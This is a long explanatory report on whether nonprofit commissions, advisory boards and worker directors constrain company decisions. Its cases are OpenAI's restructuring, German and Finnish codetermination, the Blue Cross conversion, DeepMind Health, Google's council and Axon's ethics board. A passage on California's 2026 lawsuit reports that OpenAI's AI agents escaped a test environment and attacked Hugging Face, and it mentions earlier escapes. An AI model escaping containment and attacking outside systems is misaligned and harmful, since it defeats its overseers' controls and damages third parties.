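# Nonprofit commissioners and civil-society seats at AI companies: who holds them and whether they constrain decisions

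## What a commission, a council and a board seat can each do

In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, appointed the five-person OpenAI Nonprofit Commission to advise the charity that controls it. The members were a labour leader, two foundation executives, a Republican fundraiser and, as convener, a former aide to California governors. The commission delivered its recommendations in July, but OpenAI did not have to follow any of them.

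Other AI companies have also given people from unions, charities, rights groups and universities places on boards of directors, trusts, committees and advisory councils. A company can have reasons for appointing them other than wanting their advice. When OpenAI named its commissioners, it was trying to turn itself more fully into a for-profit corporation, and Click2Houston's *OpenAI picks labor icon Dolores Huerta and other philanthropy advisers* (2025) listed the approval of the California and Delaware attorneys general among the hurdles. Fortune's *OpenAI taps high profile advisors for its nonprofit* (2025) described the commission as partly a signal that the nonprofit would survive the change. OpenAI (2025) gave the commissioners the narrow job of gathering views from communities and nonprofits about its philanthropy and submitting findings to the board within 90 days. The commission may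 still have influenced the company, but the members' distinction isn't evidence that it did. The relevant evidence is the powers that came with the seats and what the company did afterwards.

### Charities, companies and attorneys general

A nonprofit corporation has directors but no owners. It can earn money and hold shares in a business, but nobody may take its surplus as profit, because the money has to serve the purpose in its founding document. A nonprofit controls a business when the nonprofit's directors choose the directors of the business, who hire and supervise its managers. It can do this while owning a minority of the equity if it holds a special class of stock that carries the right to appoint the whole board.

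Directors of both kinds of corporation owe fiduciary duties, the legal obligations of someone who manages property or power on another's behalf. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the corporation and its purpose ahead of their own interests, and the duty of care requires them to make informed and diligent decisions. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which concluded the state's review of OpenAI's restructuring, the charity's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public beneficiaries. An outside adviser ordinarily owes no comparable duties, because she has no power to decide. A commissioner is therefore freer than a director to say what she thinks, but she also doesn't have to answer in court for a company decision that goes against her advice.

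A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Because they only have to weigh the purpose, directors who favour returns in a particular case may well have complied with the law. If they disregard the purpose altogether, only shareholders have any recourse, as Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of OpenAI's plans, pointed out in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

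Shareholders who think that directors are wasting their money can vote, sell or sue. A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are often too scattered to act for themselves, so US states give the job of policing charities to their attorneys general, the states' chief law officers. OpenAI's beneficiaries are an extreme case, because its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. A California statute gives that state's attorney general primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business there. OpenAI's charity is a Delaware corporation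 with assets in California, so it answers to both attorneys general.

### How OpenAI fits together

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since October 2025 the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business has been a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. At that point, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the Group's equity, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held 47%. The Foundation nonetheless appoints all of the Group's directors. Under the restructuring agreements, which set out conditions imposed by California and Delaware that month, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees safety across both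 organizations. The two boards have mostly the same members. By October 2026 the Foundation had eleven directors, according to the advocacy page *OpenAI Report Card*, and nine of them also sat on the Group's board. The other two are nonprofit-only directors, who may observe the Group's board but not vote on it: Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026.

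### Six powers, from weakest to strongest

| Power | What the holder can do | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Being consulted | Answer the questions that the company chooses to ask | Stop asking, or ask someone else |
| Advising in private | Put recommendations to managers or directors | Reject them without outsiders knowing |
| Advising in public | Publish the recommendations | Reject them, at some cost to its reputation |
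| Electing directors | Choose, and sometimes remove, the people who decide | Try to persuade the new directors, who vote as they judge best |
| Approving or blocking | Withhold consent from a particular decision | Rework the proposal, or argue that it falls outside the power |
| Holding an enforceable right | Have an outside authority take the company to court | Contest the case |

OpenAI's arrangements include an example of each. The community groups that spoke to the commission had only the first power. The commissioners had a mandate for the second, since they were instructed to report to the board. They also had the third, because *The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission Report* (Huerta, Lozano and colleagues, 2025), which was addressed to OpenAI, is public. Publication gives an adviser no vote, but it creates a dated record of the advisers' exact requests, which outsiders can later compare with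 what the company did.

The power to elect directors is real but indirect. Only the Foundation can appoint the Group's directors. Not For Private Gain found in the corporate filings that a two-thirds vote of the Group's shareholders can also dismiss them, though the other shareholders may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Without that limit, they could undo each appointment as soon as the Foundation made it. The overlap between the boards is the bigger problem. Nine of the eleven people who choose the Group's directors are also Group directors, with duties to a company that has investors. The coalition argued that if those nine were loyal to the business first, the power to appoint and dismiss directors would mean very little.

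A body with the right to approve or block a decision can constrain it directly. The Group needs the Foundation's prior written approval to change its stated mission, to sell its material assets as a whole, or to create most new kinds of stock with a vote on directors. Under the memorandum, the Safety and Security Committee is to have "an effective approval right" on safety, and it can halt the release of a model even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's right covers only what counts as "safety and security", and Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets that phrase. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which decisions need the committee's consent. A veto can also only block action, so a committee that can hold back a model cannot use that power to make the company pay for training programmes or share its profits.

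A promise that a court will enforce gives its holder the strongest position. Under OpenAI's memorandum with California, the Foundation must give the state's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control or a change in the Group's mission. The attorney general may hire experts to examine such a transaction at the Foundation's expense. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. But these rights belong to the attorney general, and the memorandum's terms apply only to the state and OpenAI, so a commissioner or a union that thinks OpenAI has broken it has to persuade the attorney general to act.

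California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, after its AI agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. He wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI operates and make it give up profits from the practices at issue (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and the Group as defendants, but the statutes in its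 heading concern unfair competition and public nuisance. A state can bring such claims against a company with no charity above it and no civil-society seats, so although the suit shows what an authority with access to a court can demand, it is a poor example of the restructuring agreements at work.

Even the stronger powers may go unused. When the restructuring closed, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). He was right to look for that kind of evidence, but his conclusion goes a little too far, since managers may avoid proposing what they expect a board to refuse. Kolter has also since testified that his committee twice formally requested delays to models.

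### What a seat needs in order to work

Someone who hears of a decision after the company has made it cannot affect it. The restructuring agreements address this at board level by letting Kolter attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees and receive everything its directors receive, including any further safety information the company shares with them. This helps only if employees pass bad news up. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes from OpenAI's test environments before the attack on Hugging Face.

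The committee needs people who can interpret the information it receives, because its members are part-time and judging whether a model is safe to release means working through technical tests that somebody else designed and ran. The Group must supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably requires, without charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board makes the final decision. In September 2026, however, the coalition found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to overseeing the business, although the Foundation had hired several people for its grant-making. Staff borrowed from the Group would also pose a problem, because they would be employees of the company under review.

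Tenure matters because people the company can drop take a risk when they disagree with it. An adviser usually serves for as long as the company wants advice. When OpenAI announced the commission, it set a single deadline, 90 days away, and no term of office beyond that. Directors are more secure, though either the Foundation or the shareholders can vote out the Group's directors.

The financial interests of a body and its members can also affect how willing they are to oppose the company. The Foundation's wealth is largely a stake in the company it supervises, worth about $130 billion at the changeover. It also holds a warrant, a right to receive further shares if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this rewards speed in cases where the public would be better off with caution. The two directors whom the OpenAI Foundation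 appointed to both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run the banking companies Nubank and BNY, which are both OpenAI customers featured on its website. A commercial tie need not sway a director's vote, but it gives the director something to lose by quarrelling with the company.

### A test for constraint

To constrain a company is to make it decide differently from how it would have decided without the body. Nobody can observe the decision that the company would otherwise have made, so the evidence has to be indirect. A claim that a body constrained a company is credible when four things are true together:

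1. The body took a position before the company decided.
2. The company preferred something else.
3. The decision moved towards the body's position.
4. No stronger pressure explains the move.

To show that advice changed a company's decision, we need evidence that the advice came first and that the company had preferred something else. The company's preference is harder to establish, and usually takes an earlier announcement, a budget, an internal document or sworn testimony. Much advice fails this second test. For example, Huerta and colleagues told OpenAI that its partnership with the American Federation of Teachers, a trade union, was "a good starting point" for designing AI tools with the people who will use them at work. If OpenAI then expanded the partnership, it would be continuing something it had already chosen to do. A company's acknowledgement of advice doesn't prove influence either.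 In *Built to benefit everyone*, the October 2025 announcement of its new structure, OpenAI presented its charitable plans as building on the commission's recommendations. That could be true even if OpenAI would have made the same plans anyway.

A committee can change a decision without getting everything it wants. For example, it might want a model withheld, and the company might instead release it two months late with better safeguards.

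In May 2025, when the commission was a few weeks into its work, OpenAI abandoned a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The timing alone doesn't show that the commissioners caused the change, because it doesn't rule out stronger pressures. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. That office has an interest in taking the credit, but it also had legal power over the transaction, which the commissioners lacked.

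The test will miss some real influence. Managers sometimes drop an idea because they expect a director to object, and a private conversation before a meeting leaves no record. Pressures also combine, as when a regulator takes up an argument that an advisory body made first. A body that fails the test has not been shown to have constrained the company, but it may still have had some effect.

A company's adoption rate can overstate its advisory council's influence. In a hypothetical case, a council makes ten recommendations, and a year later the company announces that it has adopted seven. Managers had already planned five of these before the council first met, and a regulator ordered the sixth. Managers had opposed the seventh but gave way after the council, and nobody else, pressed for it. The company can truthfully advertise a 70% adoption rate, but only one of the ten recommendations is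 evidence of the council's influence. The three rejected recommendations may be the clearest sign that the council was asking for anything the company did not already want.

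## Worker directors and health-care charities: evidence from before AI

European laws have put worker directors on the boards of some companies and not on those of similar ones. Employees elect these directors, usually as a minority of the board, and economists call the arrangement codetermination. Comparing the two groups of companies can come close to showing what companies would have decided without the worker directors. The few AI companies with civil-society seats differ too much for this kind of comparison, so studies of worker directors are the best available guide to what a minority on a board can achieve.

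### Germany's accidental experiment

A German stock corporation has two boards. The executive board runs the business, while the supervisory board appoints, monitors, pays and dismisses the executives and takes part in major decisions such as large investments. From 1952 almost every stock corporation, however small, had to give a third of its supervisory seats to worker representatives. In 1994 the government wanted to abolish this rule for corporations with up to 500 employees, and the opposition wanted to keep it. They agreed at the last minute that small corporations founded on or after 10 August 1994 would have no worker directors and existing ones would keep theirs permanently.

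A corporation founded in 1993 and one founded in 1995 therefore had different boards for reasons unrelated to how they treated their staff. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) used social security records of wages up to 2014 to compare West German stock corporations founded in the two years before the cutoff with those founded in the two years after it. It made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect, to account for other differences between older and younger firms. It found no sign that founders had delayed incorporation to escape the rule. The reform greatly reduced worker representation on boards. Among listed corporations with fewer than 500 employees, workers held 29.9% of the seats in the older group and 3.0% in the younger one.

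Worker directors had almost no effect on pay. After Jäger and colleagues separated each firm's pay policy from the kind of workers it employed, their main estimates of the effect ranged from 0.4% to 1.1%, too small to distinguish from zero. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an increase of more than 4%. Workers' share of the firm's income did not rise either, and when a firm was more productive, its workers received about the same part of the gain whether or not they had directors on the board.

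The results for investment are more surprising and much less certain. In an influential 1979 argument, Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that owners would stop investing in firms with worker directors because they would expect workers to take the returns. Jäger and colleagues found instead that these firms had between 56% and 80% more fixed assets per worker, such as buildings, machines and patents. But the margins of error are so large that an estimate in the middle of that range is compatible with anything from almost no difference to nearly three times as much capital. The NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020) gave a narrower range of 40% to 50%, but it summarised an earlier version of the research that used a larger sample of firms. The evidence is good enough to reject the prediction that investment would collapse, but too imprecise to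 establish the size of the increase.

It is also unclear why investment would rise. Worker directors may think further ahead than shareholders because they want the plant to still be open in twenty years. Jäger and colleagues also raise the possibility that worker directors allow managers to expand the company even when doing so doesn't benefit shareholders.

### Norway and the problem of selection

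Without a cutoff like Germany's, researchers can easily credit worker directors with benefits that come from something else. Norwegian law gives workers a right to board representation in firms with at least 30 employees, but not every eligible workforce uses it. In *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?*, Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues (2020) studied records that link Norway's workers, firms and boards from 2004 onwards. They found that workers who moved to a firm with worker directors earned more and had steadier earnings. But these firms were also considerably larger and more unionized, and a Cato Institute research brief based on the paper reports that the gains disappeared after the economists accounted for both differences. Blandhol and colleagues concluded that workers may well benefit from a job at such a firm but would not benefit from a law requiring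 worker directors.

The same mistake is possible with AI companies. If a company with an outside council behaves more cautiously than its rivals, the council may be the reason, or the company may have created a council because its managers were already cautious.

### Finland, where most representatives only advised

The Finnish case is the closest to an advisory body. A law that took effect in 1991 gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to be represented in management decisions but left the form to negotiation. If the two sides could not agree, workers could fill 20% of the seats on either a board or the management group, and the firm chose which. Most firms and their workers agreed on an advisory council. Even the representatives who took seats under the fallback rule had no say in choosing managers, setting managers' pay or workers' wages, or strikes.

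Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2025), in *Voice at Work*, compared firms above and below the threshold, before and after the law. By spring 1992, about 81% of firms with 150 to 199 employees had worker representation or were planning it. The representatives the economists surveyed and interviewed saw their job as improving communication and did not believe they had direct power over decisions.

Harju and colleagues nonetheless estimated that the law raised output per worker by about 7%, with a margin of error from under 1% to about 14%. Wages rose by around 2%, a result on the edge of statistical significance, while profit margins and sick leave did not change. Workers were hardly less likely to leave for another job, but the share who lost their jobs and became unemployed or left the workforce fell by about two percentage points, or 14%.

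This last figure is the best evidence in these studies that people without the votes to stop a decision can still change it. Managers decide on layoffs, and the representatives had told the economists that preventing them was one of their main aims. Finland's deep recession may have helped, because firms had many layoffs to consider. Harju and colleagues caution that the result may not hold in normal times.

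### What a minority can do with information

Workers who cannot see a firm's accounts have reason to doubt its claims of financial trouble, because a firm that wants to cut jobs may exaggerate. A representative who has seen the figures can tell colleagues whether the trouble is real, which makes it easier for the two sides to agree on measures short of dismissals. Worker representatives can also give management information. In a survey from the 1980s, German employers generally accepted worker directors, in particular because of the directors' knowledge of the firm.

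German worker directors can make more use of the information they get from the board because they typically also sit on the works council, a body elected by employees that has legal rights over matters such as working hours, safety and staffing changes. Some report that the board seat gives them an advantage on the council. An outside adviser to an AI company who learns something troubling has no similar second body where they can use it.

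A minority may also gain from a board's dislike of open conflict. Supervisory boards reportedly make most decisions unanimously, even with worker directors present, so the majority may amend a proposal to win those directors over. But the evidence for this is anecdotal, and one would see the same unanimity if the minority had learned not to object.

The simplest explanation for such small effects on pay is that directors with a third of the votes can be outvoted on every decision. An older result is consistent with this. In 1951 West Germany gave workers half the supervisory seats in large coal and steel companies, and a 1981 study by Jan Svejnar, cited by Jäger and colleagues, found a wage increase of 6%, although it used industry averages rather than records of individual firms. Another possible explanation, that German unions had already won whatever pay rises were available, is less convincing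 because Jäger and colleagues found no larger effect in industries where few collective agreements applied and firms had more freedom over pay.

Worker directors may also care more about jobs than about wages. Harju and colleagues cite studies of Danish, Norwegian, Swedish and German firms that suggest board representation reduces dismissals. They see mixed evidence on wages and some evidence of higher productivity in the wider research, including a 2022 review by Jäger, Schoefer and Shakked Noy.

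These findings don't transfer easily to a commission or council at an AI company. German worker directors are elected by their colleagues and can vote, unlike advisers appointed by a company. Even Finland's advisory councils rested on a legal right, with board or management seats as the fallback, and employees chose the representatives from among themselves. A body that a company set up voluntarily and could dissolve would be unlikely to have a larger effect than these did. The studies also measure averages across many firms and years, so they could easily miss a director's influence on a single rare decision, such as whether to release a dangerous product.

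### How Blue Cross of California's offer grew

The conversion of Blue Cross of California is a single case with no comparison group, but it is more relevant to OpenAI's restructuring because the dispute was over how much a charity should receive when a nonprofit's business becomes a for-profit company. The company's first offer is also on the public record.

In 1993 Blue Cross, a tax-exempt health insurer, moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks. It sold 20% of the subsidiary's shares to investors and kept the rest. State law required a nonprofit that converted to for-profit status to give the full value of its assets to charity. Blue Cross argued that it owed nothing because the parent was still a nonprofit and had merely restructured. The regulator, California's Department of Corporations, at first accepted this.

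Consumers Union, the advocacy group now known as Consumer Reports, did not, and neither did the California Medical Association or several legislators. Judith Bell of Consumers Union later described the events to a North Carolina General Assembly study commission, which was considering rules for that state's own Blue Cross insurer. According to Bell, Blue Cross of California agreed in March 1993 to give health charities $5 million a year for 20 years, or $100 million in all. California's Corporations Commissioner, Gary Mendoza, rejected that sum as too low, and in May 1994 his department demanded a plan showing how the public would benefit from the restructuring. Blue Cross then offered to donate some of its WellPoint shares. Harry Snyder of Consumers Union told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that this still fell short, because the company had no right to keep holding the money.

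By September 1994 Blue Cross was proposing a foundation with more than $2 billion, and the dispute shifted to who would run it. The Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Plans to Use $2 Billion for Foundation* (1994) reported that the insurer's 19 directors were to become the foundation's directors, under a chairman who also sat on WellPoint's board. Mendoza saw a possible conflict of interest. His department held public hearings around the state that December, and a coalition of 170 community organizations campaigned for the full market value and an independent board.

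Mendoza approved a $3.2 billion plan in September 1995. The following year the money went to two new foundations, the California HealthCare Foundation and The California Endowment. Robert Ross, a former president of the Endowment, later became one of OpenAI's commissioners. Thirteen of the Endowment's 20 board members had no history with Blue Cross. Former Blue Cross directors kept a majority on the HealthCare Foundation's board, which Bell attributed to the national Blue Cross association's conditions for using its trademarks.

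WellPoint's general counsel, Tom Gaiser, gave another explanation for the size of the gift, telling Governing that the charities "were the beneficiaries of our good performance." Share prices only partly support him. A rising market could account for much of the increase in the value of Blue Cross's WellPoint stake from $2.2 billion in September 1994 to $3.2 billion later, but not for the jump from the original offer of $100 million to more than $2 billion. In May 1994 the stake had been worth $2.4 billion, about 24 times that offer.

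Pressure clearly enlarged the charity, but it is harder to divide the credit between the regulator and the advocates. Mendoza had the legal power, and WellPoint wanted his approval for a $1.89 billion merger. The Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Proposal to Create $3.2-Billion Foundation Gets State OK* (1995) described settling the charity question as crucial to getting that approval. The advocates had no vote or seat at Blue Cross, but until they objected, the department had been willing to let the company pay nothing, so their main achievement was probably to make the regulator use powers it already had. The American Prospect contrasted California with Georgia, where another Blue Cross insurer converted in 1996, to show how much a charity can lose if regulators fail to act.

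### Money without control

The nonprofit had owned 80% of WellPoint before the conversion. Afterwards the HealthCare Foundation held about 53 million WellPoint shares, which it was supposed to sell, passing 80% of the proceeds to the Endowment. Until it sold them, it did not control all of their votes. In June 1996 Wilmington Trust's *Schedule 13G* (1996), a disclosure that large shareholders file with the US securities regulator, reported that Wilmington had sole voting power over 30.4% of WellPoint's shares but could sell only 800 of them. The filing does not name the owner, but investors other than the foundation held only about 20% of the company, so at least some of those votes must have come from the foundation's shares.

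Richard Daugherty, a former trustee of North Carolina's Blue Cross, told that state's study commission in 1998 that a foundation should have no business control over the insurer, and that he had heard California's arrangement worked this way. His account of California is second-hand, but it fits the plan to sell the shares. The advocates had mainly demanded full payment and a charity independent of the company, and had not campaigned for one that would keep governing the insurer. OpenAI's charity, by contrast, kept the right to appoint the business's directors, and the Blue Cross case offers no evidence on how well a charity can use that right.

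## 2016 to 2022: the first outside boards at technology companies

The outsiders whom technology companies began appointing in 2016 had only the powers that each company chose to give them, unlike German and Finnish worker representatives, whose role was established by law. None of the four bodies described here could block a decision. The bodies differed greatly in what they were allowed to see and in how much trouble their members could cause by resigning.

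### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft formed the Partnership on AI, a membership organization, in September 2016. By October 2020 it had more than 100 members, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). Over half were nonprofits, civic organizations or human rights groups such as Human Rights Watch, but membership gave them no vote inside Google or Facebook.

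The partnership did take positions, such as opposing the use of algorithms to assess the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial. This advice was for courts and prisons and didn't ask any member company to give up anything in particular. As VentureBeat noted, the partnership also rarely disclosed which members had contributed to a policy paper, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had resisted a recommendation or agreed with it from the start.

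Access Now, an international digital rights organization, wrote in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that it looked forward to helping create and enforce ways of holding people accountable for harm to human rights. It resigned about a year later, in October 2020. In its resignation letter, it wrote that civil society had a shrinking role in the partnership and that it had not found that membership changed companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted an outright ban on technologies such as face recognition for mass surveillance, and saw no prospect that the partnership's publications would match that position. Terah Lyons, the partnership's executive director, replied that the partnership worked closely with technology companies to adjust their behaviour.

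That work happened in private, so it is hard to say who was right. The letter is also weak evidence of how much power a resignation has, because Access Now was one of more than 100 members and was not asking any company to reverse a specific decision.

### DeepMind Health's reviewers

The reviewers at DeepMind Health could see much more. DeepMind, a British AI company that Google bought in 2014, announced the health unit and a panel of outside reviewers in February 2016. The unit was created to work with the National Health Service. The panel had nine members, including its chair, Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017). DeepMind had invited them, but according to DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017), they could ask any question, explore any area and reach their own conclusions. They met four times a year and published annual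 reports. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society praised the company for giving them unfettered access and a budget without making them sign non-disclosure agreements.

One serious matter for the reviewers to examine was a hospital's transfer of millions of patient records to DeepMind, which the UK's privacy regulator said in 2017 was illegal. The hospital was working with DeepMind on Streams, an app that alerts clinicians to patients who need attention. In their second report, in 2018, the reviewers asked the company to clarify its business model, according to BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018). They also raised questions about its relationship with Alphabet, Google's parent company, and its potential to become a monopoly, as Lovett reported in *Independent review of DeepMind raises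 questions over company's business model, monopoly threat*. King (2018) welcomed the scrutiny in the company's reply, *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, writing that the reviewers' "robust challenges make us better".

The announcement that Streams and its team would move to Google Health UK came five months later, in November 2018. Royal Free London, the hospital group that had worked with DeepMind on the app, explained the move as a way for Streams to grow. The reviewers could ask how close the unit was to Google, but their mandate to scrutinise its contracts, security and products gave them no say in whether it joined Google. The company could therefore be open with them and still make the most important decision about the unit without their agreement.

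### Google's nine-day council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Walker (2019) wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council would consider difficult questions under Google's AI principles, such as face recognition and fairness. It was to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a report summarising the discussions. The eight members were five academics, the heads of two think tanks and the chief executive of a company that developed autonomous systems for the defence industry. Google had picked them and said they would speak for themselves, not for their institutions.

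One of the think-tank heads was Kay Coles James of the conservative Heritage Foundation. On 1 April a group of Google employees published an open letter demanding her removal over views they called "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (Kowitt, 2019, *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with 'Anti-LGBTQ' Views Off A.I. Council*). Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders signed the letter, according to Common Dreams' *Worker Power Wins* (2019). Dyan Gibbens, the defence executive, was also a contentious choice. Thousands of Google employees had already protested against the company's work on drone imaging for the US Air Force, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's AI council faces blowback over a conservative member*. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, declined his seat.

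On 4 April Google added a note to its announcement saying that the council could not function as intended and that Google was closing it. The council had never met, as AIwire's *Ethical Dispute Ends Google's AI Ethics Panel* (2019) reported, so it never took a position for Google to follow or ignore.

Google's employees changed the company's decision within days, even though they had no seats on the council. They had asked Google to remove one member, but it abolished the whole council and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions. Google needed its employees much more than it needed the council, and closing the council was an easy way to end the argument.

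### How Axon's board worked

Axon, formerly called Taser, makes the electric-shock weapon that 94% of US police agencies have deployed and is the country's largest producer of body-worn cameras. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board to advise it on new policing technology. The board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) states that its job was to guide the company and "not to formally approve particular products".

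By then the board had eleven members, with backgrounds in AI, privacy, law, civil liberties and policing. Barry Friedman, a New York University law professor who later chaired the board, directed the university's Policing Project, a nonprofit centre that Axon asked to provide the board's staff. Axon had invited more people from civil liberties and racial justice groups, but most of them declined. In April 2018 a coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP told the board that an ethics process would not be legitimate unless it centred on people from the most heavily policed communities. The coalition also wanted the board to rule out real-time face recognition on body cameras from the outset.

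Axon paid each member $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two full meetings. Some members refused the money for meetings or gave it to charity. The company also agreed to written operating principles, under which it would discuss ethically risky products with the board before launch, explain how its algorithms worked and describe the data used to train them. Employees could take concerns to a board member who acted as ombudsperson. At first Axon's presentations left little time for discussion, and on one occasion members learned about a product only shortly before they were due to discuss it. Axon responded by sending material earlier and scheduling meetings around product development. The Axon AI Ethics Board reported that, as of June 2019, it had received all the information it had asked for.

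In return, members signed non-disclosure agreements, which had put off some of the civil rights advocates. Members could discuss a technology once it was public, but not products still in development or any that Axon dropped. An adviser who resigned over a secret project might therefore be unable to tell anyone why.

### The 2019 promise on face recognition

The board's first major advice was about face matching, which identifies a person by comparing their face with those in a database. The board concluded that the technology was not reliable enough for body cameras, especially given its unequal performance across races and genders, and recommended that Axon commit to not developing face-matching products. It also said that no jurisdiction should adopt face recognition without an open, democratic process.

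Axon accepted the recommendation on 27 June 2019, the day the report came out. The Policing Project presented this as a response to the board in *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019). But chief executive Rick Smith's statement was narrower than the recommendation. He said Axon would not be commercializing face matching on its body cameras "at this time", as quoted in Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*.

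This case is weaker evidence of constraint under the four-part test than it looks, because it is doubtful that Axon wanted to do anything other than what the board advised. Axon did have a commercial reason to want face recognition, which could help it sell software subscriptions to police forces as cameras became cheaper (Michigan Public, 2018). But Smith had already said in August 2018 that the technology was not accurate enough (Biometric Update, *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*). When the board published its advice, Axon told it that no employees were working on putting face matching into a product.

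The board had been meeting since April 2018, so it may have influenced Smith before he spoke that August. But civil rights groups were making the same argument at the time, and the facial recognition company Kairos had reportedly refused to work with Axon. The board's achievement was probably to get a public promise from a company that had already decided to wait. The promise was still useful, because the company would have to explain itself if it changed course.

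In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), former members said they had also influenced Axon's decision to withdraw a new software tool that collected data from social media. If they did, this is better evidence that the board constrained Axon than the promise on face recognition, since Axon presumably wanted the tool when it built it. But the claim comes from the members themselves, and it is hard to judge without knowing who else objected to the tool.

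### A year of work on the Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told the board about ION, its plan to develop a Taser that could be mounted on drones and robots. Tasers work only up to 25 feet, so police facing an armed person often use guns instead. A Taser on a drone might let them stop the person from a distance without killing anyone. American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year, and the whole board took the possible benefit seriously.

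According to *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), the members spent more than a year on the proposal. They set aside uses such as crowd control and considered only a small trial in which police would use the drone when getting close to someone would endanger an officer. The safeguards they wrote for this trial would have required a supervisor to unlock the weapon before each use, a human to make every decision to fire, and a legislature to authorize the police agency to use it. Axon would also have needed to be able to disable the drones of a customer who misused them.

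In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the trial, even assuming Axon adopted every safeguard. The four in favour thought the safeguards reduced the risks enough to justify testing something that might save many lives. The majority doubted that police would follow the rules. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, which vary widely in quality. Courts often protect officers from being sued, and officers fired by one agency often find work at another. The majority also worried that a successful trial would lead to sales far beyond the carefully chosen agencies in it, and that competitors would sell armed drones with fewer controls.

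Less than three weeks later, before the board had explained its reasons to the company, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones after all. The new plan was much more ambitious than the one the board had rejected. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith proposed stopping mass shootings by installing the drones in schools, with remote operators using the schools' surveillance cameras (Barrett 2022, *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*). The board had never evaluated this use. Axon told members shortly before the announcement, and they pleaded with it to hold back.

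Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June, four days after the announcement. They included Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI. Since only eight members had voted against the trial, at least one of the nine must have voted for it. Members on either side of the armed drone question could object to Axon breaking its promise to consult them.

### Whether the resignations stopped the drone

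Axon announced a pause as the members left. This is the strongest evidence of constraint from any of the four bodies. The board had taken its position before the announcement, Axon had shown that it wanted to go ahead, and the company then moved towards what the board had asked for.

The resignations may not have been the main cause of Axon's pause. The proposal had also provoked a public outcry, and EFF (2022), a digital rights group, thanked people who had objected on social media as well as the board members. One of EFF's own lawyers had been on the board, so the group had no obvious reason to play down the members' part. Friedman and colleagues said that Axon paused "in light of" the resignations, but they were describing the effect of their own protest. The two pressures also strengthened each other, because the resignation of the company's own ethics advisers gave reporters a better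 story, and the public attention already on Axon made it more embarrassing. The resignations probably made a difference, but it is impossible to say whether Axon would have paused without them.

Axon may have given up little by pausing the project. The company had said that it would have a working proof of concept within a year, but after the resignations Smith told Police Magazine that the school drone was "an idea, not a product" and a long way off. He also regretted that the members had left before Axon could discuss their technical questions. Friedman responded in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* that if the drone was at least a couple of years away, Axon had reason to wait and no need to bypass the board.

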